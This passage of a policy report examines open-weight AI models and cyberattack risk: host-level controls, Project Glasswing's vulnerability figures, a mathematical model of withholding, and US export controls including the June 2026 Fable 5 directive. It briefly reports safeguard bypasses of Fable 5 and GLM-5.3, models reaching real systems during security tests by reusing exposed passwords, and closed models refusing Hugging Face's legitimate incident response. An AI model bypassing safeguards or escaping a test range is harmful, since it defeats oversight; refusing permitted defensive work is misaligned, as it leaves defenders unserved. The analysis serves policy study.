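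The best remaining place to apply controls is probably at the companies that run open-weight models for customers. Many users rent access because they lack the hardware for the largest models. These companies see the requests and can use the same filters, identity checks and bans as the developer of a closed model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, and that policy should concentrate on them instead of on model files. Stout also doubts that US law would allow a ban on downloading a free model.

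However, hosts can catch only attackers who use them. A well-funded group can buy its own hardware, and a group like UNC6508 can use somebody else's. Several companies may also host the same model, so a customer banned by a strict host can move to a laxer one. Duties on hosts would therefore be most effective against criminals with little money or skill, and much more effective if all large hosts had to follow them.

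### Keeping the benefits

There is a case for publishing weights despite these risks. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so confidential records never reach the developer. It pays only for computing, can adapt the model to its work, and can keep using the same version even if the supplier changes or discontinues it. Hugging Face relied on this independence when it investigated its July break-in.

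Open weights also benefit research. AISI warns about their dangers but uses them in some of its own safety work. Rosati and colleagues could check the claims in *Deep Ignorance* only because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models. Stout argues that subscriptions costing $200 a month can't protect billions of devices, whereas cheap local models might screen messages for phishing or look through security logs.

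The economic benefits of open-weight models are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced open-weight models and had to infer their value from research on open-source software, a much older and broader field.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting publication, partly because customers can also weaken the safeguards of closed models that they are allowed to fine-tune. Its alternatives include retesting a model after someone modifies it and making companies liable for harm from the modified models they deploy. These duties would make honest businesses more careful, but they would not affect people who modify models in secret, who are the main danger with hacking.

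Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release. Developers would publish less capable models freely, while more capable ones would have to meet stricter safety conditions. Only verified users with approved purposes might receive the weights of the most dangerous models. This would preserve most of the benefits, since summarising documents or screening email does not require the best hacking model. The top tier would be difficult to run, because a single verified user could leak the weights to everyone. The scheme also needs common standards, which do not yet exist. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

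## Does holding a model back slow attackers more than defenders?

Holding a model back can give selected defenders a head start of several months. In Project Glasswing, the best-documented attempt so far, defenders found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them, which wasted much of the head start. Withholding a model probably slows beginners the most and well-resourced states the least. Nobody has measured how much it slows ordinary defenders, most of whom don't get the model either.

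### The argument for withholding

Security researchers have long argued over whether to publish a newly found flaw at once, which forces the software's maker to act, or to warn the maker privately and publish later. Happe and colleagues note that software makers and national response teams prefer the private warning. Withholding a model extends that approach from a single flaw to a tool that can find thousands. The argument for it has four premises:

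1. Attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere.
2. Defenders get the withheld model early.
3. Defenders use the time to find and fix flaws.
4. The fixes reach the systems at risk before the capability spreads.

If all four premises hold, attackers eventually get a strong model but have fewer flaws left to find. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If one premise fails, much of the benefit disappears.

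### Do attackers lack a substitute?

For four or five months, attackers without access to a strong closed model had no substitute that could build complete exploits. OpenAI released a comparable model within weeks of Mythos Preview, but it was closed and had safeguards. The first open-weight equivalent was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in August. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests.

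Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that attackers no longer needed the best models for routine break-ins. He thought the beginner who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model.

A published model can substitute for a withheld one only if the attacker can run it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which is more than a lone criminal is likely to own, although many could rent access. Attackers also need time to adopt a new model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model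 an attacker ran. Seven weeks after Lambert's comment, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and named cheap open models as one cause, though it did not single out GLM-5.3.

### Who gets early access?

Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. It later gave access to about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By early June, the first group had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

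The two hundred partner organisations are a tiny share of those at risk, but they include companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, whose software many others use. One fix from such a company can protect all the customers who install it. But it doesn't protect an organisation's own neglected website or forgotten password, the weaknesses that agents exploited in many of the attacks in autumn 2026. To find those with Mythos Preview, the organisation itself would have needed access.

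### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Outsiders can judge only part of Project Glasswing. Partners don't publish a tally of the flaws they fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*), but Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws it finds in open-source software. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the security firm VulnCheck. The November figures come from Cornelißen.

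| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The people who maintain open-source projects, often volunteers, had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a fix tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these will never get a fix, because maintainers don't accept every report as a real vulnerability.

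VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone. Cornelißen found that the numbers differ because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The higher number is the better measure of fixes, but even by that count, 88% of reported flaws had no fix.

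Much of the delay occurs before maintainers hear of a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. By October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000 of them.

Outside security firms checked only about 17% of the findings and judged 94.2% of those to be valid, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. But Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, found that only one of five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos was real, and it was minor. Of 34 later reports that curl has published, its developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. False reports take up time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws.

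Little is public about how long a fix takes. The technology site devtake gives an average of about two weeks for confirmed critical flaws, in connection with Anthropic's Claude Security product. The figure is second-hand, and an average for completed fixes leaves out flaws that have not yet been fixed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious flaws had passed the company's 90-day deadline without public disclosure. Anthropic gave the maintainers another 30 days.

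VulnCheck has catalogued 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. But defenders may instead have fixed the useful ones in time, which was the purpose of early access, and the count is consistent with both explanations.

### Do the fixes arrive in time?

A fix protects only the people who install it, and it also reveals where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's public fixes into working attacks on Firefox, and Google has found attackers' agents doing the same with other software. Finding and fixing more flaws can therefore increase the danger to people who install updates slowly. Nobody has published how many machines run the fixed versions of software in Project Glasswing.

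The capability lag gives defenders roughly four to seven months. Under Anthropic's existing policy, a software maker can take 90 days to produce a fix, and users then have 45 days to install it before Anthropic publishes the technical details. The total is about four and a half months, nearly as long as the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. For serious flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic is cutting both periods to 30 days.

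Anthropic's reason for the change weakens the case for relying on secrecy. Different models increasingly find the same flaws, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect late entries, but the company also reports more rediscovery. When a friendly researcher finds the same flaw, the software's maker gets a second warning, but when a criminal finds it, defenders lose their head start on that flaw, even if the withheld model is still secret.

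Shorter deadlines also put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. Some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, can't be fixed within 45 days, and Anthropic says it will agree on separate timetables for these.

### A mathematical model of withholding

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) expresses the argument as equations and compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The equations cover three groups: "sophisticated adversaries", who can look for substitutes when a developer withholds a model; "opportunistic adversaries", who mostly depend on easy public access; and "distributed defenders", the many independent organisations and maintainers who protect systems.

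| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T*<sub>S</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub> | Time until sophisticated adversaries (S) or defenders (D) can use an adequate substitute |
| λ<sub>S</sub>, λ<sub>D</sub> | Rates at which they obtain one, so the average wait is 1/λ |
| *q*<sub>S</sub>, *q*<sub>D</sub> | How much the capability directly adds to each group's abilities |
| *n*<sub>r</sub>, η | Defenders' reach under policy *r*, and how productive wider participation is |
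| α, β | How much harm attackers' capability causes, and how much defenders' capability prevents |
| *m*<sub>r</sub> | Harm from opportunistic misuse |
| *b*<sub>r</sub> | Other benefits, such as privacy and competition |
| *I*<sub>r</sub> | One-time loss from a release that nobody can undo |
| ρ | Discount rate, which gives later effects less weight |
| τ, μ | Length of the early-access period, and the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place |
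| δ, *f* | Share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter, and the friction they add to legitimate work |

The welfare from a policy is the discounted total of benefits minus harm, less the one-time loss:

*W*(*r*) = ∫ e<sup>−ρt</sup> [*b*<sub>r</sub>(*t*) − *H*<sub>r</sub>(*t*)] d*t* − *I*<sub>r</sub>

In the simpler, linear version, harm at any moment is

*H*<sub>r</sub> = *h* + α*q*<sub>S</sub>*X*<sub>S</sub> − β(*q*<sub>D</sub> + η*n*<sub>r</sub>)*X*<sub>D</sub> + *m*<sub>r</sub>

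Here *h* is the harm that would happen anyway, and each *X* is 0 until the group has the capability and 1 afterwards. When a developer withholds a model, a group has the capability for a discounted share λ/(λ + ρ) of the future. When the developer publishes the weights, everyone gets the capability immediately in Commey's basic version, so the share is 1.

#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that attackers with the capability cause 1 unit of harm a year, and defenders with it prevent 1 unit. Publishing the weights also enables opportunists who cause another 0.1 units. The discount rate is 0.5 a year, so harm a year from now counts about 61% as much as harm today. Defenders would take two years on average to find a substitute (λ<sub>D</sub> = 0.5). For simplicity, the example ignores other benefits, safeguards and irreversible losses.

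Withholding helps if attackers would take four years on average (λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.25), but does harm if they would take only six months (λ<sub>S</sub> = 2) and nothing else changes.

| | Attackers take four years | Attackers take six months |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' share of the future with the capability, if withheld | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Defenders' share, if withheld | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Added harm if withheld | −0.17 | 0.30 |
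| Added harm if published | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Better choice | Withhold | Publish |

With these numbers, the two policies are equally good when attackers take 16 months. But fast attackers alone do not justify publication. If opportunists caused 0.4 units of harm instead of 0.1, withholding would be better even in the six-month case. Opportunists have few other ways to get the capability, so publication immediately gives them nearly all of the capability's benefit. This matters for hacking because beginners gain so much from agents.

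#### The value of a head start

The example leaves out early access for selected defenders. Commey calculates the chance that a representative defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the planned public release:

μ/(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

If the developer plans no public release, the second factor is 1, and the chance is the attackers' average time divided by the sum of the two groups' average times. The table below assumes that attackers take five months on average, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. This is only an illustration, because one case can't establish an average.

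| Defenders' average time to put protection in place | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | About 91% |
| Three months | 63% |
| Six months | 45% |
| One year | 29% |

A longer early-access period hardly helps defenders who are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one does no better. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested fixes and protected systems, rather than to a date.

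#### What the results depend on

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions in a more complex version. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access followed by release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey widened that range, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

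The equations are mainly useful for showing what someone would have to measure. Commey lists six unknown quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many people would attack only if the weights were public. The capability lag does not measure the attackers' delay, because some attackers may get a model before its public release and others may be unable to run it afterwards.

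The equations also leave out some relevant effects. For example, they assume that the selected defenders don't leak the model, that their fixes work, and that defensive work never helps attackers, although a published fix can help them.

Developers' judgements on this question are unreliable because developers have money at stake. Withholding a model protects a company's subscription income even if it brings no security benefit, and publishing it can win the company users while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

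### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, gave the reasons in a September essay. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defenders often have no such signal. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also reports Chismon's point that defenders work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Attackers, by contrast, usually lose little when an attack fails.

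If attackers can use a new model at once while defenders need months to adapt, releasing it to everybody on the same day favours attackers. That supports withholding it at first from everyone except selected defenders. But the case for withholding is weaker if those defenders have to work slowly, because they get less done in any given head start.

Events in 2026 are consistent with both points. By September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have used the time well, or attackers may have been slow to start. The NCSC saw attacks rise that autumn. Happe and colleagues agree that the short-term effect favours attackers, but think cheap testing may eventually help many organisations that could never afford experts.

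### The case against withholding

Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He expects that everybody will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer, and wants governments to focus on better security instead of strict safeguards and export bans. He was right that open-weight models were catching up, since GLM-5.3 arrived about two months later. But running the strongest open-weight models still takes far more computing power than a desktop has, and the argument for withholding a model requires only a useful delay, even if attackers eventually get the same capabilities. A few months' delay is also compatible with better security, because it is most useful to organisations that are improving their defences.

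Another objection is that restrictions push attackers to private models, where the original provider can no longer monitor them or warn their victims. The NCSC's finding that many attackers use open models or illegal resellers is consistent with this, but attackers also choose open models because they are cheap and rarely refuse. Withholding a new model also leaves older hosted models available, and Cisco Talos found that hackers of all skill levels still mostly used closed models. The objection is stronger against strict filters and bans on existing services than against withholding a new model.

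#### The refusal at Hugging Face

Restrictions can also hinder defenders in an emergency. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff used other agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder and find out which credentials it had exposed. They first tried leading closed models, but these refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they ran themselves. This also kept the evidence, including sensitive details of the break-in, away from outside providers.

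Happe and colleagues identify the model that refused as Anthropic's Opus, but Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers. Either way, the problem was the safeguards on models that Hugging Face could already use, so the episode provides little evidence about whether to withhold a stronger model. It does show the value of having some capable open-weight models, because Hugging Face might otherwise have had no good alternative. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models but good enough for this job.

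One incident can't show how often such refusals happen or how much harm they do. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and preparing a vetted private model for work those models refuse. Commey suggests providers could also offer identified responders an emergency mode, with detailed records and a later review of its use. Both measures would help defenders without giving every attacker the same access, but they have to be set up before an emergency.

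### Attacking agents in audited settings

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes a compromise between publishing attack skills and avoiding them. Defenders would build strong attacking agents, keep them in audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend. They could then see which attacks are coming without giving the attacking agents to everyone.

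This is a form of withholding, so it depends on several of the same premises, including that somebody fixes the flaws the agents find and that nobody steals the agents. It is also unclear how fully anyone can separate defensive skill from attack skill, since both involve finding and testing flaws.

Keeping agents inside a range has proved difficult too. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Strong isolation is needed to prevent this, though audits would help investigators work out what had happened.

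The British government is developing a related system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly describes plans for "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Chismon cautions that making autonomous defence safe enough to use is still an unsolved problem. He advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports, and to keep improving their security by traditional means while the research continues.

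## Can export controls limit who gets capable models?

Export controls can slow the training of new models by limiting who gets advanced chips, but they can't recall weights already published. The one US attempt to require licences for access to hosted models led the developer to switch them off for everyone.

### What a licence rule can cover

An export control forbids people to send certain goods, software or technology to foreigners without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls for items with both civilian and military uses. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives a foreigner controlled technology inside the country, so a company may need a licence before its own foreign engineers can work on a design.

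For AI, a government could require licences at four points.

| What needs a licence | What the control could do | US position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Make it harder to train models and to run large ones | In force for China and for companies based there, including much of the computing power they rent abroad |
| Weights | Stop developers sending a closed model's weights abroad | Added to the control list in January 2025, never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
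| Hosted access | Stop foreigners using a model over the internet | No general rule, but Commerce required licences for two models for 18 days in June 2026 |
| Supplies to named companies | Cut particular firms off from American technology | Available through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special licences |

### From weights to rented computing

The US has been tightening its limits on sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended them to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to an office or data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters of the extension in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

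The Biden administration first tried to control model weights in its last week, in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and added a new category for the weights of some closed models. The threshold was more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about nine times that many. The rule would also have covered some weights produced abroad with American technology.

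The rule exempted published weights, as US export law generally does for information anyone can obtain. It would therefore not have restricted open-weight models, which attackers can download. It was meant to keep the strongest closed models from being moved to, or stolen from, poorly protected places.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Developers never had to apply for a licence under it, so no one knows from experience how well a control on model weights works.

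The US then loosened its chip controls before tightening them again. From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the US, and safeguards against unauthorized remote use.

Remote use had become the main gap in the chip rules, because a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had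 been late to restrict it, and President Trump suggested that the delay may have been meant to protect relations with China. A well-written control can still fail if officials have diplomatic reasons not to apply it.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on rented computing from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's reasons include cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption". Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts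 to users.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. A leading training run uses tens of thousands of chips or more, which would be far above the threshold, while one copy of Kimi K3 running on 64 chips would be far below it. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the development of new models than to stopping a hacking group from running an existing one.

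The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The change left the US with more control over the computing power used to make models but no standing export category for the models themselves.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Five months before the rule on rented computing, Commerce tried to control access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

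Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter on 12 June from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick was worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

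The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. An internet address shows at most where a customer is, and a payment card doesn't prove citizenship. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, called the bypass narrow and the flaws it exposed minor and already known. It argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

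Two weeks later, Anthropic had tested the claim in more detail. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If so, the order withheld almost nothing that attackers couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the tests covered only the technique Amazon reported. On 12 June, officials could not rule out that a more skilled attacker would get further with it.

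The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

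Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the general rules don't cover. Such letters are common in the chip trade. This one covered every foreigner, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that they usually concern named foreign customers who may be involved in weapons programmes.

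Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the legal questions. Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

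The government can argue that export law has always covered intangible technology as well as goods. Loveless sets out this reading in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this reading, the export-control system exists to control exactly this kind of model, one with both civilian and military uses. If officials thought a bypass might give foreigners dangerous hacking skills, they could reasonably stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services.

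Critics doubt that a model counts as "technology" under the regulations. The term means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The regulations do list "models" as an example of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with language models in mind.

The bigger doubt is whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since the weights stay on the provider's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, and the House has passed it. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS does not yet have this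 authority.

Commerce might have found a stronger legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers the theory that each answer is the export, because the user does receive it. Working exploit code, for example, might itself be controlled technology. But the letter named the two models, not particular outputs, and BIS has previously held that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it. Commerce could instead have added models of this kind to its published control list. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing temporary category for newly identified technologies, so that every developer would have known what level of capability needed a licence.

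No court has settled the matter. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter at any time, and the company that received it would have to comply before suing.

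The November rule mostly avoids this problem by regulating the sale and use of chips, over which BIS has much clearer authority. It restricts who can rent computing power without declaring that renting is an export. But Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's assertions about data centres that already serve Chinese customers are open to challenge.

### What the shutdown cost allies and defenders

The general public could not use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. It had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it completely, and they could use older Claude models instead. The new filter is a more lasting problem because it interrupts harmless programming and debugging more often. Anthropic said it would try to reduce these mistakes.

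Security teams lost access to Mythos 5, a model meant specifically for them. Approved American organisations got it back after two weeks. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still negotiating access for other partners in the United States and abroad. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the European Union would be included. The order made no exception for allied governments, although Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

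An export control that delays allied defenders also harms the country that imposes it, because countries use much of the same software. A flaw that a German or Japanese team fails to find may be in a program that American hospitals use.

The order also barred foreign employees, including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), American policy researchers Graylin and Rosenwasser cite an estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US developers are foreign-born. The order would have locked out a smaller share, since many foreign-born staff are American citizens. Commerce removed the restriction on foreign employees for Mythos 5 on 26 June.

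Tech Policy Press suggests that access to a hosted capability may be harder to regulate than goods or software, because the technology stays in one place while people everywhere use it. The events of June 2026 only partly support this. Anthropic switched the models off within hours, which is impossible with shipped chips or a published file, but it could not switch them off only for foreigners. A licence rule would probably work better for a model like Mythos 5, whose users are a short list of vetted organisations. The exemption of 26 June was essentially such an arrangement.

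### Moonshot AI and the response to distillation

In 2026, Moonshot AI faced threats of US sanctions and addition to the Entity List because American officials believed it had distilled Claude. A White House official also accused it of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

Adding Moonshot AI to the Entity List would have changed less than it might seem, because the company is based in China and suppliers already needed a licence to send it advanced chips. Listing would extend the licence requirement to other American items and might deter foreign suppliers who want to stay on good terms with the US government, but it would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3. Financial sanctions would go further by barring Americans from doing business with the company. They could also hurt American firms that build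 products on its models, as Anysphere did with Composer 2.

An industry letter opposed broad limits on open models. By early December there was no public sign that the government had carried out either threat against Moonshot AI. The government had instead restricted rented computing, which affects all Chinese developers, whether or not they distilled anything. American companies had also made their models harder to distil.

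These measures may be slowing Chinese developers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and thought the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

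The sources were anonymous, and Chinese companies that want the rule changed have a reason to exaggerate its harm. The rule had also been in force for only a week, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. Z.ai partly got around the delay by releasing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It was based on a model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times the size.

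Slower releases would lengthen the capability lag. Suppose each new open-weight model is three months behind the best closed models when it comes out, and closed models improve steadily. With a release every six months, the lag would vary between three and nine months and average six. With a release every twelve months, it would vary between three and fifteen months and average nine, giving defenders three more months on average. The gain would be smaller if another developer released a model in the meantime, and larger if a shortage of chips also made each new model worse.

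### After the weights are public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a point where anyone who wants a capability must go through a supplier that a government can regulate.

American export controls cannot stop attackers from downloading capable open-weight models, partly because the strongest ones come from Chinese companies that do not need an American licence to publish. Even if Congress banned Americans from publishing weights, an attacker could still download GLM-5.3.

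Controlling computing power is more promising, because few companies make the best chips. Chip controls can delay the next model, though they cannot make existing models less capable. They can also limit how many copies of a very large model somebody can run at once, which matters to a state that wants to attack thousands of targets. They have little effect on a small gang, which needs few chips, may rent them under a false name or use a victim's machines, and is often based in a country the rules don't cover.

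Export controls could also restrict access to hosted closed models, to stop rival developers from distilling them (training their own models on the outputs). The companies that host these models already try to prevent this, so an export rule would add legal penalties more than technical protection. A named company is easy to regulate if it needs American goods, customers or banks. Moonshot AI needs some of these, but a criminal group using a downloaded model does not.

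Export controls affect criminals mainly by delaying when the models they download become available. That benefit disappears if a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent model, and American companies also publish open-weight models.

### Do controls speed up rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying technology to China has backfired. After three years of tightening chip limits, they say, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed because the limits forced Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. They also point out that Beijing discouraged its developers from buying the H200, a better chip than China's own, even after Washington allowed some sales. The Chinese government evidently preferred to build up its domestic chip industry.

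The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence that export controls caused the narrowing. Chinese developers might have caught up even faster with all the chips they wanted, and SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index shows the gap widening again during 2025. Moonshot AI's forecast suggests that American chips are still hard to replace. In the long run, however, pressure to design Chinese substitutes may weaken the controls, so using them to delay Chinese developers could eventually reduce American influence.

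The objection about other countries is harder to dismiss. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana said its Fugu Ultra offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the order, and add that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have based national models on Qwen.

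Training a large model takes longer than a day, so the order could have affected only how and when Z.ai presented GLM-5.2. The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out in 2025, months before the order. Price also explains much of the popularity of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, and most of that period came before any control on access.

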